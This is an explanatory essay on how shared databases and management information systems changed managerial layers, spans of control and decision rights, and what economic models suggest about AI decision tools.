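# How databases changed organisations, and what that suggests about AI decision tools

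## Databases, decision tools and the parts of an organisation's structure

A database is an organised store of records that several programs and departments share. Firms and public bodies began putting their records on computers in the 1950s and pooling them in databases in the 1960s. When computers arrived, some people forecast that the number of middle managers would shrink and authority would concentrate at the top. Organisations now also use computers to make forecasts from their records, and AI systems recommend, take and carry out decisions that employees used to make. How did managers, the power to decide and everyday work change when organisations pooled their records, and what caused those changes? How reliable a guide is that experience to the effects of AI?

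### One customer, three files

At a plumbing-parts wholesaler, sales, stores and accounts might each keep their own customer file. When a builder moves to new premises and tells the salesman, the salesman corrects the sales file, but stores keeps delivering to the old address and accounts keeps sending invoices there. Accounts also knows that the builder has paid nothing since March, but sales, whose file doesn't record debts, accepts another large order. Anyone who wants complete information about the customer has to consult all three departments and reconcile their records.

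If the three departments share one set of records, someone enters the new address once and everybody has it. The salesman sees the unpaid invoices before taking the order, and the managing director can see them without asking anyone. Bergin and Haigh, in *The Commercialization of Database Management Systems, 1969–1983* (2009), describe a similar case, in which a firm's programs for money owed to it and money it owes hold much the same names and addresses. They point out that the saving grows with each further program that uses the shared data. They also list the political problems that sharing raises: who owns the data, what form to store it in, and who may see it. These questions hardly came up when each department had its own file.

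A database management system, or DBMS, is the software that makes such sharing workable. It defines, stores, protects and retrieves the records, and every program that uses them has to go through it. One of its most important features, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in *A Veritable Bucket of Facts* (2006), is that it shields people and programs from the details of physical storage. Technicians can rearrange the database or move it to another machine without breaking the programs that depend on it. The DBMS also checks each user's permissions, so a firm can let a storeman look up delivery addresses but not debts.

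### From recording to acting

A DBMS records and retrieves. Other kinds of system, most of which draw on a database, do more with what it holds.

A management information system (MIS) summarises an organisation's operating records in reports for managers. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) is packaged software that runs many business functions, such as orders, purchasing, stock, payroll and the ledgers, on one shared database. It records, retrieves and summarises data, and can also carry out routine steps because the package contains procedures as well as data. Predictive analytics uses statistical forecasts from recorded data to guide decisions. An AI decision tool is an AI system that predicts, recommends, decides or acts on matters that a person in the organisation used to decide.

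The builder's account shows the steps in order.

| Step | At the plumbing wholesaler | Systems that typically perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A clerk enters an order for £8,000 of boilers | DBMS, ERP |
| Retrieving | The salesman calls up the builder's unpaid invoices | DBMS, ERP |
| Summarising | A monthly report shows what all builders owe, by region | MIS, ERP |
| Predicting | A model puts the chance that this builder will default at 9% | Predictive analytics, AI decision tool |
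| Recommending | The system advises a credit limit of £5,000 | AI decision tool |
| Deciding | The system sets the limit, and no employee reviews it | AI decision tool |
| Acting | The system holds the order and writes to the builder for a deposit | AI decision tool |

The steps did not occur in chronological order. General Electric designed its manufacturing control system of the early 1960s to calculate the best order quantities and place the orders automatically, so the design already covered both deciding and acting. But programmers had written the rule, and anyone who could read the program could find it. Most AI decision tools derive their predictions or course of action from data, or work out what to do case by case, so they can handle decisions for which nobody has managed to write a rule.

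Whether a system recommends or decides depends on how the organisation uses it as well as on the software. Suppose a credit clerk accepts every limit the system advises, because refusing one means filling in a form and explaining the refusal to a superior. In practice the system then decides the limits, whereas in a firm where the clerk overrules it every week, the same program only recommends them.

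### How the database came about

Before databases, a firm kept its data in separate files on punched cards or magnetic tape, and programmers wrote the layout of each file into every program that used it. A single large job such as payroll might take dozens of programs, run one after another. Haigh remarks in *How Data Got its Base* (2009) that adding one digit to the employee number could take "Herculean efforts". Disk drives, which manufacturers offered as a mainstream option from 1962, promised an improvement because a computer could jump to any part of a disk instead of winding through a tape. But while programmers could easily tell the machine to read a certain track on a certain platter, they had no easy way to tell it to find customer account 15274.

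The phrase "data base" came from a different source, the American military. SAGE, an air-defence network begun in the 1950s, had to give all its operators the same up-to-date picture of bombers, fighters and bases. The System Development Corporation, which wrote the software, used the term for the shared collection of data behind the various displays. Haigh places its origin in or before 1960. *Nineteen Sixties History of Data Base Management* (Olle, 2006), written by a participant in the committee work of the period, dates its first appearance to 1963. The corporation went on to promote the idea to business, and the idea kept its military associations. A database was expected to reflect events as they happened and answer anybody's question within seconds.

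Working database software came out of factory administration. Charles Bachman designed the Integrated Data Store (IDS) at General Electric because the company had many factories and could not afford to write a separate integrated system for each. According to *How Charles Bachman Invented the DBMS, a Foundation of Our Digital World*, in Communications of the ACM, his team tested a prototype on real data in the summer of 1963, and it ran twice as fast as a custom-built system doing the same work. Programs could reach the disk files only through IDS, which held a description of each type of record and of the links between types, so technicians could add a field or move a file without changing the programs. This is still the core of what a database management system (DBMS) does, though the term did not yet exist. Early IDS would still have disappointed a manager, because getting any information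 from it meant writing a program, and the first packaged versions could not restrict parts of the data to particular users.

IBM's counterpart, the Information Management System (IMS), grew out of work with North American Rockwell on the vast number of parts in the Apollo moon programme, and IBM distributed it to other customers from 1968. It arranged records in a strict hierarchy, whereas IDS allowed a network of links. In 1965 CODASYL, the industry body behind the programming language COBOL, set up a group to extend the language with facilities like Bachman's. Its members first called it the List Processing Task Force but, as Olle recalls, decided at a meeting in Minneapolis in May 1967 that the name gave practitioners the wrong impression. Renamed the Data Base Task Group, it gave these products a common name and published reports in 1969 and 1971 that set out what a DBMS should be: one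 system that served programmers and non-programmers, handled overnight batches and live enquiries, and could show each program only its own portion of the data. No supplier ever implemented the whole specification, but the concept of a DBMS outlasted it.

In systems of this generation, designers had to fix the links between records in advance, which made data much harder to share. Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970 removed this constraint. A relational database stores data in tables, and the person writing a query specifies how to join them, so a department can combine records in ways the designer never foresaw. Haigh judges this necessary, "if not sufficient", for large databases shared between departments. Relational systems needed far more computing power than was available in the 1960s. They became commercially significant in the early 1980s and gradually displaced the older mainframe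 products during the 1990s. Large firms also adopted ERP in the 1990s, buying integrated systems from suppliers such as the German company SAP, whereas an earlier generation had tried to build its own.

### The integrated system, as promoted and as built

A list of inventions like this one gives a misleading idea of what organisations had. In 1959 the consultant Charles Stein told a conference of the American Management Association about an "integrated management information system" that would meet every information need of every level of management. Within a few years the idea dominated discussion of business computing. *Inventing Information Systems* (Haigh, 2001) shows that its keenest advocates were the "systems men", company specialists in forms and procedures who hoped the computer would get them out of the accounting department and win them the confidence of top executives. It also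 shows that computer makers liked the idea because it required many disks and terminals. Both groups pictured the firm's information as a pyramid, with payroll and invoices at the base, routine reports in the middle, and models at the top that executives could use to try out decisions before making them.

The promise was about power as much as efficiency. *Lost In Translation* (Haigh, 2002) quotes a 1965 Univac advertisement that offered painless "centralized control of decentralized operations". Centralisation was already a selling point before anyone had a system to test it on.

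Haigh found no record that any major company produced a fully integrated, firm-wide management information system (MIS) in the 1960s or 1970s. Analysts had planned to work down the hierarchy from the president, asking each manager what information the job required. But managers were poor at describing their needs completely and formally, and a system built on their answers would have been out of date by the time it was delivered. There were also technical problems. When programs use one another's data, a small change in one program's data format can disable the rest, and the computers of the time were far too small for such a system. In 1966 the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers and found that all of them were working on objectives for an eventual "total" system, but none treated connecting its existing programs as an immediate goal or planned to put a terminal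 in the boardroom.

The label "MIS" spread anyway. RCA applied it to a spare-parts inventory system because the system periodically issued accounting reports. Since the total system was eventually meant to include everything, almost any program could be called its first phase. The same happened in Sweden. *The Totally Integrated Management Information System in 1960s Sweden* (Sjöblom, 2011) followed the projects at Volvo, Saab, Asea and the airline SAS, and found that all had limited ambitions to inform executives. It also found that early problems forced the firms to scale the projects down, and that they ended as limited systems for planning materials. A narrower project at Volvo, begun in 1986, did better. *MIS management information system at Volvo Car Corporation*, an account by the system's developers, describes how it combined figures on sales, stocks, finance and the car market for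 the managers of one function, marketing and sales.

The arrival of the DBMS revived the larger hope in the early 1970s, and again practice fell well short. Some firms did integrate a good deal. McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft maker, claimed to have merged 264 files on parts, production and stock into one central database, which made the 95 programs that used them much easier to change. This helped programmers, but Haigh reports that surveys of the early 1970s found no firm in which managers, or even analysts, used the database directly. In a 1975 survey of large industrial firms, about a third had some advanced file or database system, and only two claimed a database for the whole company. Installations of the leading packages for IBM machines then grew from about 1,400 in 1974 to 5,841 in 1979, by the figures that Bergin and Haigh collected. Even at the end of the decade, though, a market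 report put DBMS use at under a quarter of the IBM market.

In 1968, only 44% of data-processing installations had disk drives and 28% had no tape drives, according to a trade-magazine survey that Haigh cites. A researcher who visited a "computerised" firm in those years most likely saw a machine processing payroll and billing in batches. Findings about clerks or managers from such a study are evidence about automated paperwork, not shared records, and citing them as a test of what databases do is a mistake. It is an easy mistake to make because writers at the time used "computer", "data base" and "MIS" loosely.

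Later studies need to be read with some of the same care. Haigh notes that when nearly every large firm had a DBMS, many still had hundreds or thousands of disconnected and duplicated databases and no easy way to merge them. This was the wholesaler's problem with its three files, on a larger scale. We can therefore conclude little from a firm having a DBMS unless we also know which departments shared which records, and whether a manager could consult them without a programmer's help.

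### Layers, spans and the right to decide

The forecasts about databases concerned the shape of organisations, and imprecise terms cause confusion here too. Suppose the plumbing wholesaler has grown. A managing director now oversees three regional managers, each of whom oversees three branch managers. Each branch manager has six sales and stores staff, which makes 54 people on the front line.

A management layer is one rank in the chain between the head of an organisation and its front-line staff. The wholesaler has two, the regional managers and the branch managers. The span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. It is three for the director, three for each regional manager and six for each branch manager. If the front line stays at 54 people, removing a layer must widen at least one manager's span.

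A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given kind of question. At the wholesaler, a branch manager may grant a customer credit up to £5,000 and a regional manager up to £25,000, and anything larger goes to the director. Centralisation is the movement of decision rights towards the top or the head office, and decentralisation is the reverse. Both terms apply to one kind of decision at a time. The firm could move credit decisions to head office in the same month that it lets branches choose their own staff. Whether it had become more centralised overall would depend on how much each decision counts.

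Now the firm installs a shared database and removes the three regional managers. Nine people report directly to the director, and the firm has one management layer. Somebody must take over the credit decisions between £5,000 and £25,000. If the firm raises the branch managers' limit to £25,000, it has decentralised. But the director can now see every customer's balance on a screen, and may prefer to take those decisions personally and cut the branch limit to £1,000. In that case the firm has centralised. The organisation chart is the same either way, so counting layers cannot show which way authority moved. Nor does the chart support the common assumption that people lower down have more say in a flatter firm.

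Written limits can also mislead, which is why economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. For example, large credit applications have always gone to the director. If the director sees only the branch manager's covering note and signs nearly every time, the director has the formal authority but the branch manager has most of the real authority. If the director is given the customer's full payment history, real authority may shift upwards without any change in the rules, but not if the director is too busy with nine direct reports to open the file. If the director starts approving whatever limit a credit model recommends, effective control passes to the people who built the model and chose its cut-off. They may work in another department or for a supplier, and they are outside the reporting line between the director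 and the branch.

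## How the cost of information shapes a hierarchy

Whether a firm should change its structure after installing a shared database depends on how its managers spent their time before. If they condensed figures, answered questions or checked on staff, easier access to records saves some of that time. The firm can then employ fewer managers, have each one supervise more people, or let someone else make the decisions. Economists have developed a family of theories about each of these tasks, and the theories predict different effects from the same database.

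### What managers are for

Roy Radner (1993) and Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) model managers as processors of information. One person can read only so many reports in a day. If the wholesaler's director cannot take in the daily figures of nine branches, three regional managers can each condense three sets and pass up a summary. Each manager gets quicker at reading their own region's figures, but somebody has to write and read every summary, and detail gets lost. Software that totals the figures does some of this condensing, so Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, read these models as predicting fewer layers when information becomes easier to process. But layers also create more work because reports have to be passed upwards, so in the same models easier communication makes a tall hierarchy easier to run. A management information system (MIS) both condenses and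 transmits reports, so on this account it could either reduce or increase the number of layers.

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains how organisations handle problems when nobody can tell in advance who will know the answer. When people can tell, they go straight to the specialist, as a householder with a dead socket calls an electrician. When they cannot, it makes sense to teach front-line staff the common problems and have them pass the rest up to people who know more. This creates a knowledge hierarchy, which keeps routine questions away from those whose time is scarcest. In *Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies*, Pieri, Tariq and Vatiero (2026) find the same idea as far back as Exodus, where Moses appoints chiefs of thousands, hundreds, fifties and tens to judge small matters and bring him the hard ones. They also quote Alfred Sloan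 of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but it is on exceptions". A database's effect on such a hierarchy depends on whether it makes it easier to find answers or to ask questions.

The remaining family of theories concerns effort and obedience. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) imagined two men loading a lorry together. An onlooker can see how much they loaded but not which of them slacked, so it makes sense to have someone watch them, and to let that person keep whatever is left after wages as an incentive to watch well. Oliver Williamson (1967) argued that a firm's head loses some control at every rank an order passes through. If each of three ranks carries out 90% of what it is told, the bottom rank carries out about 73% of what the head intended. Cheap records help with both problems, because a supervisor can check more people from a screen than by walking the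 floor. That points to fewer supervisors, each overseeing more people. But Ewens and Giroud also include in this family the theories in which ranks motivate people by giving them a promotion to work for. Software can take over the checking, but it doesn't replace those promotions, so a firm that removes ranks because its records have improved may have to find some other reward.

### A worked example

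The knowledge hierarchy is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. The version here follows *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013), which simplifies Garicano's model to two ranks.

Suppose a large wholesaler has 1,000 front-line staff, and each of them meets one problem a day. They solve a share *a* of the problems themselves and pass the rest up. Every question takes a fraction *h* of a manager's day. On average, then, each member of staff uses up *h*(1 − *a*) of a manager's day, and a manager with one day to give can look after

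*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *a*))

people. This is the span of control. With *h* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, each member of staff takes a tenth of a manager's day, so the span is 10 and the firm needs 100 managers.

The values of *a* and *h* depend on two costs. The acquisition cost is the cost of finding an answer yourself, and the communication cost is the cost of asking someone else for it. Lowering the acquisition cost raises *a*, because staff can handle more by themselves, while lowering the communication cost reduces *h*. The table shows both changes with purely illustrative figures.

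| | *h* | *a* | Span | Managers needed | Problems staff settle each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| A database makes answers easier to find | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 | 40 | 800 |
| Cheaper communication makes it easier to ask | 0.1 | 0.3 | about 14 | 70 | 300 |

The firm cuts managers both when it adopts the database and when communication becomes easier. But staff settle 300 more problems a day than before with the database, and 200 fewer with easier communication. Counting only the managers would miss this difference.

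The value of *a* falls in the bottom row because the firm chooses to teach its staff less when the telephone improves. Suppose that fitting parts to obsolete boilers makes up 5% of a clerk's problems and that a manager costs £60,000 a year. At *h* = 0.2, passing these problems up uses 1% of a manager's time, or £600 a year. If training the clerk to deal with them costs £400 a year, the firm trains the clerk. Once a question takes half as long, passing the problems up costs only £300, and the firm saves money by dropping the training. Cheaper training has the opposite effect. If the training had cost £800 at *h* = 0.2, the firm would have sent these problems to the manager, and a searchable parts catalogue that cut the cost to £400 would have led it to train the clerk instead. If the firm in the bottom row had kept its training unchanged, the span would have reached 20 and it would have needed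 only 50 managers, rather than another 20 to answer questions that staff no longer learn to answer.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with an ambassador and a nurse. A century ago, an ambassador made decisions on matters as serious as war and peace, because asking the capital took too long. Faster communication has made the job closer to a salesman's. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they have access to the necessary information.

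A lower communication cost can narrow spans instead of widening them. In the firm with the database, *h* = 0.2, *a* = 0.8 and the span is 25. If a new messaging system halves *h* and staff then learn so much less that *a* drops to 0.5, the span narrows to 20 and the firm needs 50 managers instead of 40. Managers spend less time on each question but get far more of them. Bloom and colleagues prove more generally that a lower acquisition cost gives staff more autonomy and managers wider spans, while a lower communication cost reduces autonomy and can widen or narrow spans.

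A wider span also doesn't necessarily remove a layer. Suppose the span is the same at every rank. With a span of 10, the 100 managers report to 10 senior managers, who report to the head, so there are two management layers. With a span of 25, the firm needs only 40 first-line managers, but it still needs two layers because a single layer could cover only 25 × 25 = 625 of the 1,000 staff. To drop a layer, it would need a span of at least 32 (32 × 32 = 1,024).

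Bloom and colleagues class enterprise resource planning (ERP) as a way of cutting acquisition costs, partly on survey evidence, and company intranets as a way of cutting communication costs. They tested the predictions on American and European manufacturers. The wholesaler's database can cut both costs. When a salesman looks up a builder's unpaid invoices, he gets an answer easily. When the director looks up the same invoices without phoning the branch, the record replaces a conversation between ranks. The same records can therefore move decisions down or up the hierarchy, depending on who can consult them and who knows how to act on them. In the firms of the early 1970s, where only programmers could get anything out of the database, neither cost had fallen much for managers or their staff.

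Pieri and colleagues extend the simple model to account for people having to learn the new technology too. Its faults also create exceptions that nobody has met before. If the wholesaler's new system confused its clerks and *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the span would shrink to about 8 and the firm would need 120 managers. In the extended model, depth and span can rise or fall, and the Italian firms that Pieri and colleagues studied added layers after investing in technologies such as cloud computing and data analytics.

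### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

The argument so far assumes that knowledge can be passed on if someone pays to send it. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" argued that much of the most useful knowledge cannot. He meant knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is sailing half empty. Statistics leave out small differences between cases, and Hayek thought those differences were often what mattered. He was defending the price system against central economic planning, so applying his argument inside a firm takes some care, but it fits the wholesaler well enough. The database shows that the builder has paid nothing since March, while the branch manager knows that the builder's largest client went bankrupt and that a new contract starts in June.

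Cheap storage makes it worthwhile to record things that no ledger had room for, so what head office can know is not fixed. The branch manager could type in what they know about the builder. But they would have to think of recording it and want head office to know, and they may not be able to put into words why this builder seems a better risk than another with the same story.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1992) turned Hayek's point into a problem of organisational design. If knowledge is expensive to pass on, a firm can pay to get it to the person with the right to decide, or give that right to the person who has the knowledge. But people lower down may have different interests from the firm's. A branch manager on commission will lean towards granting credit, because the sale counts this month and any bad debt falls on the company next year. The director has more reason to get the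 decision right but has worse information.

On this view, a database that improves the director's information strengthens the case for taking the decision away from the branch. This assumes that the branch was deciding because the director lacked the facts. The knowledge hierarchy implies the opposite for ERP because it assumes that branches passed decisions up when they lacked the facts themselves, so giving them those facts lets them make more decisions themselves.

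Even within the theory of incentives, the result depends on what the records contain. Canice Prendergast (2002) pointed out that better measures of results favour delegation. If head office can see each branch's bad debts month by month, it can base the manager's pay on profit after bad debts and leave credit decisions to the manager. Better measures of what people do have the opposite effect, because they let a superior dictate the method. Bloom and colleagues cite George Baker and Thomas Hubbard's 2004 research on American lorries, where on-board computers showed how carefully drivers drove. As a result, firms moved haulage in-house, gave drivers weaker incentives and delegated less.

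### AI that works and AI that advises

Ordinary software can also answer the question itself, so that nobody has to learn anything. Bloom and colleagues sketch this case too. Suppose a program takes over the easiest 300 of the wholesaler's 1,000 daily problems. Staff who used to settle 500 now settle 200, and the other 500 still go to the managers, because the program handles only problems that never reached them. If the firm cuts its staff to 700 to match the remaining work, it still needs 100 managers, and the average span falls from 10 to 7. Automating routine work can make an organisation look more top-heavy even though nobody has changed who decides what.

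AI can also take on problems that experts solve without being able to explain how. Ide and Talamàs add this kind of AI to Garicano's model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025). People in the model differ in the share of problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who answer workers' questions. The span follows the same formula as above. All AI agents have the same level of knowledge, and firms can run as many copies as their computing power allows, whereas a human expert has limited hours.

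The results depend on whether the AI is allowed to work alone or only give advice, and on how its knowledge compares with that of the people already there.

| Kind of AI | Where some people move | Spans of those who stay solvers | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as a worker | From routine work into problem-solving | Narrower for the most expert, wider for the least expert | The most knowledgeable; the least knowledgeable lose unless the AI is good enough |
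| Works alone, knows as much as a solver | From problem-solving into routine work | Wider | The most and the least knowledgeable |
| Only advises | From problem-solving into routine work | Wider | Chiefly the least knowledgeable; the most knowledgeable may gain or lose |

The least obvious result is in the top row. When AI can do a junior's work cheaply, the best experts find it more profitable to supervise AI than people. The remaining human juniors must take their questions to less expert colleagues, some of whom were recently juniors themselves, so they solve fewer problems. The top experts also supervise smaller teams, because the AI can solve fewer problems than the people it replaces there and so refers more questions to them. In one of Ide and Talamàs's numerical examples, a question takes half of a solver's time and the AI can solve 42.5% of problems. By their formula, the most expert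 solver goes from supervising eight or nine people to supervising three or four AI agents. About the upper half of the population earns more than before, and the rest earn less. If the AI can solve 85% of problems, roughly the bottom 63% and the top 5% earn more, while the people in between, whose knowledge is closest to the AI's, earn less.

AI that only advises gives juniors a cheap expert to consult and does not compete with them for work, so it helps the least knowledgeable workers more than AI that works alone does. However, total output is lower because computing power that could have done the work stands idle. A government that restricts AI to advice would, in this model, make pay more equal but lose some output.

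The model allows firms at most two layers, so it is of little use for studying the depth of hierarchies. Pieri and colleagues read it as predicting shallower hierarchies, which is understandable because it produces some firms made up of one expert and a set of AI agents, with no human ranks. But it cannot show what happens to the middle of a hierarchy with six or ten ranks, which was the subject of most forecasts about databases.

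Its prediction of who wins depends on two further assumptions. The first is that there is always more work than people and AI together can do. If computing power outgrows the supply of work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The second is that some people can always solve problems that the AI can't. Once the AI can solve everything the best experts can, those experts lose too.

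In Ide and Talamàs's model, the cheaper communication that earlier technology brought always moves people out of problem-solving and into routine work, because the best experts can then serve larger teams. AI can move people in either direction, a difference that matters for any argument from databases to AI. The same system may count as junior in a firm of specialists and as an expert in a firm of novices, so knowing that a firm has adopted AI is not enough to predict how its structure will change.

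### Decisions that still need a person

Ide and Talamàs let AI do the work and hold constant the time it takes to ask for help. Farach, who works at Microsoft, does the reverse in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), where AI reduces the time a manager spends coordinating each subordinate. AI does not reduce the part of that time spent on consequential decisions that nobody can easily try out beforehand. In a newsroom, for example, AI can write up the everyday items, but the editor still decides whether to publish a disputed one.

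Write *c*₀ for the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes today, *f* for the part that AI cannot remove, *K* for the amount of AI the firm uses, and γ for how effective it is. The share then becomes

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + γ*K*)

and the largest possible span is 1/*c*. At the wholesaler *c*₀ was 0.1, which gave a span of 10. Suppose that *f* is 0.02. When AI has halved the removable part, *c* is 0.06 and the span is about 17. When AI has removed nine-tenths of it, the span is about 36. However much AI the firm adds, the span never gets past 50, so 1,000 staff will always need at least 20 first-line managers. If *f* were zero, the span would grow without limit and the need for managers would shrink towards nothing.

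In this model, whether AI will do away with middle managers depends on whether *f* is above zero, but Farach assumes values for *f* rather than measuring them. Pan and colleagues provided some evidence in 2026 by testing how well AI models choose between courses of action in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% when it would emerge only after much more work. These results make it plausible that some hard decisions are still beyond AI. They do not show that human managers make those decisions better, and as Farach acknowledges, training improved the models' scores.

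A decision can also stop needing a manager's judgement without any improvement in judgement. If a firm can cheaply run both versions of a marketing campaign and keep the better one, nobody needs to judge in advance. The ceiling on a manager's span also depends on the number of decisions needing judgement growing with the number of subordinates. An editor who must make one hard decision per newspaper, however many reporters there are, has a fixed burden, which does not by itself limit the span. Ewens and Giroud's finding that American public companies became flatter after adopting AI fits models with and without a ceiling, because spans widen in both, at least until they near the ceiling in the first.

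Managers who use AI best earn more than the others at first. The others eventually catch up if all managers need the same amount of time for the hard decisions that AI leaves to them, but the pay gap lasts if some managers need less time than others.

### Power, trust and law

These models assume that a firm adopts whichever structure produces most. In practice, the people who choose the structure often hold posts in it. A regional manager whose job is to answer questions has little reason to help build a system that answers them, and may also decide which records the branches can see. Neither *h* nor *a* accounts for the disputes over who owns data, which Bergin and Haigh listed among the costs of sharing it, or for bargaining and office alliances. A firm may keep a layer of management for years because nobody wants to fight over removing it.

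Trust affects the numbers in the formula, although the formula treats them as properties of the technology. A clerk who suspects that the system logs every question as a sign of weakness may guess instead of asking. The manager's workload then falls and the span looks wider, but some of the answers are wrong. A director who doubts the figures on the screen will telephone the branch as before, so the communication cost does not fall. The problem is more acute with AI, because managers save no time if they recheck every recommendation and give up real authority over the decision if they recheck none.

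If a statute reserves a decision for a doctor or a named official, a fall in the cost of information won't move it to a clerk or a machine. Ide and Talamàs mention regulation as one reason an AI might be confined to advice, and Farach lists accountability among the things the residue might stand for. Both take the rule as given. If accountability keeps *f* above zero, better software won't lower *f*, but a change in the law could do so at once.

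## Management layers and middle managers

In 1958 the American management professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the Harvard Business Review. They used the new term "information technology" for a combination of fast computers, mathematical methods of making decisions and, further in the future, programs that could imitate higher-order thinking. They predicted that within thirty years it would shrink middle management and let top managers take back decisions they had delegated. "Middle manager" has never had a precise meaning, but at the plumbing wholesaler it would cover the regional managers and probably the branch managers.

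### The forecast and its premises

Leavitt and Whisler saw middle managers mainly as a link between the top of a firm and its operations. These managers collected figures, condensed them and sent them up, then turned the decisions they received into instructions. A regional manager at the wholesaler, for example, adds up three branches' sales every Friday and passes the director's new price list back down. He also settles many small questions himself, such as how many boilers each branch should stock.

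A computer could take over managers' planning only if somebody could write down how to do it. Leavitt and Whisler expected specialists in operations research to work this out. They compared the change to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, in which engineers took over the planning of factory work from the workers who carried it out. They predicted that programs would plan stock and production, and that the managers who used to do the planning would follow the programs' plans.

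Decisions would still move upwards only if top managers wanted to make them, and Leavitt and Whisler believed they did. They thought firms had decentralised because top managers could no longer keep up with the size and complexity of the business, and that most would go back to making decisions themselves once a computer let them keep up. Their prediction depends heavily on this assumption, because the same computer could just as well let each branch choose its own stock.

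The two professors expected middle management to shrink but not disappear. Many jobs would become more routine and lose status and pay, while a smaller group, including the people who designed the programs, would move up into top management. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) compares the predicted organisation to an hourglass, with senior managers at the top, clerks and first-line supervisors at the bottom, and very few people between them.

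### Simon's machines and Drucker's boom

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, was bolder than Leavitt and Whisler about the technology. In a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he wrote that he thought machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation by 1985. But he expected firms to divide the work between people and machines according to comparative advantage. Suppose a computer is ten times as good as a manager at setting stock levels and twice as good at calming an angry customer. While computer time is scarce, the firm gains most by having the computer set stock levels and the manager deal with the customer. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND paper, similarly argues that as programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between person and machine depends less on feasibility and more on economic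 and other consequences.

Simon thought many of middle managers' decisions were repetitive enough for machines to make, so he too expected the people who made them to become a smaller share of the workforce. But he thought hierarchies would survive, with managers spending more time designing and maintaining the system and less time making its daily decisions. Comparative advantage also protects managers less if computer time stops being scarce. In Ide and Talamàs's model of AI, people who know less than the machine lose their jobs once computing power outgrows the supply of work.

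In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell wrote that research was about to bring the computer to "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgement and intuition. A footnote in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, a 1960s collection, groups this passage with Leavitt and Whisler's article as predictions that extrapolated from the rapid progress of the 1950s.

The best-known reply came from the management writer Peter Drucker, in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*. He recalled experts saying that by 1980 a "total information system" would leave all decisions to the computer or to top management. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely", he wrote, because a boom in middle management began just as the forecasts were appearing and lasted twenty years. By his account, much of the growth was in specialists such as market analysts and tax accountants,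 who contributed knowledge and often had nobody reporting to them.

Drucker was right about the numbers, but they do not establish what effect computers had. Firms were growing, and larger firms need more managers. Computers might have held the increase down, added to it, or made no difference. The boom also did not test the forecast under its own conditions, because nobody had managed to build the total system. Haigh recounts that some of the system's promoters retreated publicly in the late 1960s. The boom is strong evidence against the forecast's timetable, however. A firm that cut its regional managers in 1965 because it expected the total system would have had nobody to add up its sales.

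Drucker had moved much closer to the forecast he had mocked by the time he wrote *The Coming of the New Organization* (Harvard Business Review, 1988). *The Coming of the New Organization* describes a large company that asked what information its managers needed, where it came from and how it flowed. From the answers, it appeared that perhaps 6 of its 14 management layers existed only because nobody had asked these questions before. The company already had "data galore", so it was the questions that exposed the surplus layers, not a better computer, and the company could have asked them earlier.

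### Sixteen studies and two answers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies published between 1960 and 1988. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers after computers arrived and nine pointed to more. Half of the sixteen studies did not count managers or ranks, and for those Pinsonneault and Kraemer inferred the likely effect from changes in managers' work or authority.

Some of the support for Whisler's forecast came from his own research. He interviewed people in 19 insurance companies and reported in 1970 that computers had reduced the number of levels of management. Ida Hoos had found in 1960 that office automation merged middle managers' jobs and cut their number substantially. A 1988 study of the whole American economy found that industries that invested more in computing employed fewer managers and more sales staff, though the full effect took up to five years to appear. When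 two divisions of one firm merged and adopted computer conferencing, the firm lost middle managers from the line of command but gained staff specialists higher up, and total employment stayed the same.

By contrast, a shoe manufacturer that computerised its merchandising and production planning cut its clerical workforce by 17% and increased its managerial workforce by more than 22%. Marshall Meyer's 1968 study of 254 city, county and state governments found more management levels where departments had automated, as did studies of 110 New Jersey manufacturers and 38 smaller ones. In 53 state employment agencies, Sheila Klatzky described a "cascade" in which automation freed the lowest managers from routine work, their superiors handed some of their own tasks down to them, and the same happened at each rank up to the top. Middle managers ended up with larger jobs, though their number did not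 necessarily grow.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the studies that found growth were stronger as a group because they were more numerous, more systematic and drawn from more sectors. They still declined to conclude that computers increase the number of middle managers. Of the seven opposing studies, only Hoos's defined "middle manager", and the term could cover anyone from a first-line supervisor to someone just below the executives. If automation turns ten supervisors into clerks and creates five planners, whether a researcher reports a loss or a gain in middle managers depends on which of these jobs they count.

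Hardly any of these studies tested a shared database either, since most dealt with systems for routine operations. One study, of an integrated management information system (MIS) at General Motors in the 1980s, came closest to what Leavitt and Whisler had imagined. Top managers there could bypass the chain of command and see information that middle managers had controlled. The researchers could only guess whether any middle managers lost their jobs as a result.

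### Who controls the computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer suspected that the contradictory results came from different kinds of organisation. Their explanation revises two of the 1958 premises. It holds that middle managers mainly relay information in some organisations, but in others they make judgements that are hard to write down. It also holds that top managers can use computers to replace middle managers only where the top managers control the computers.

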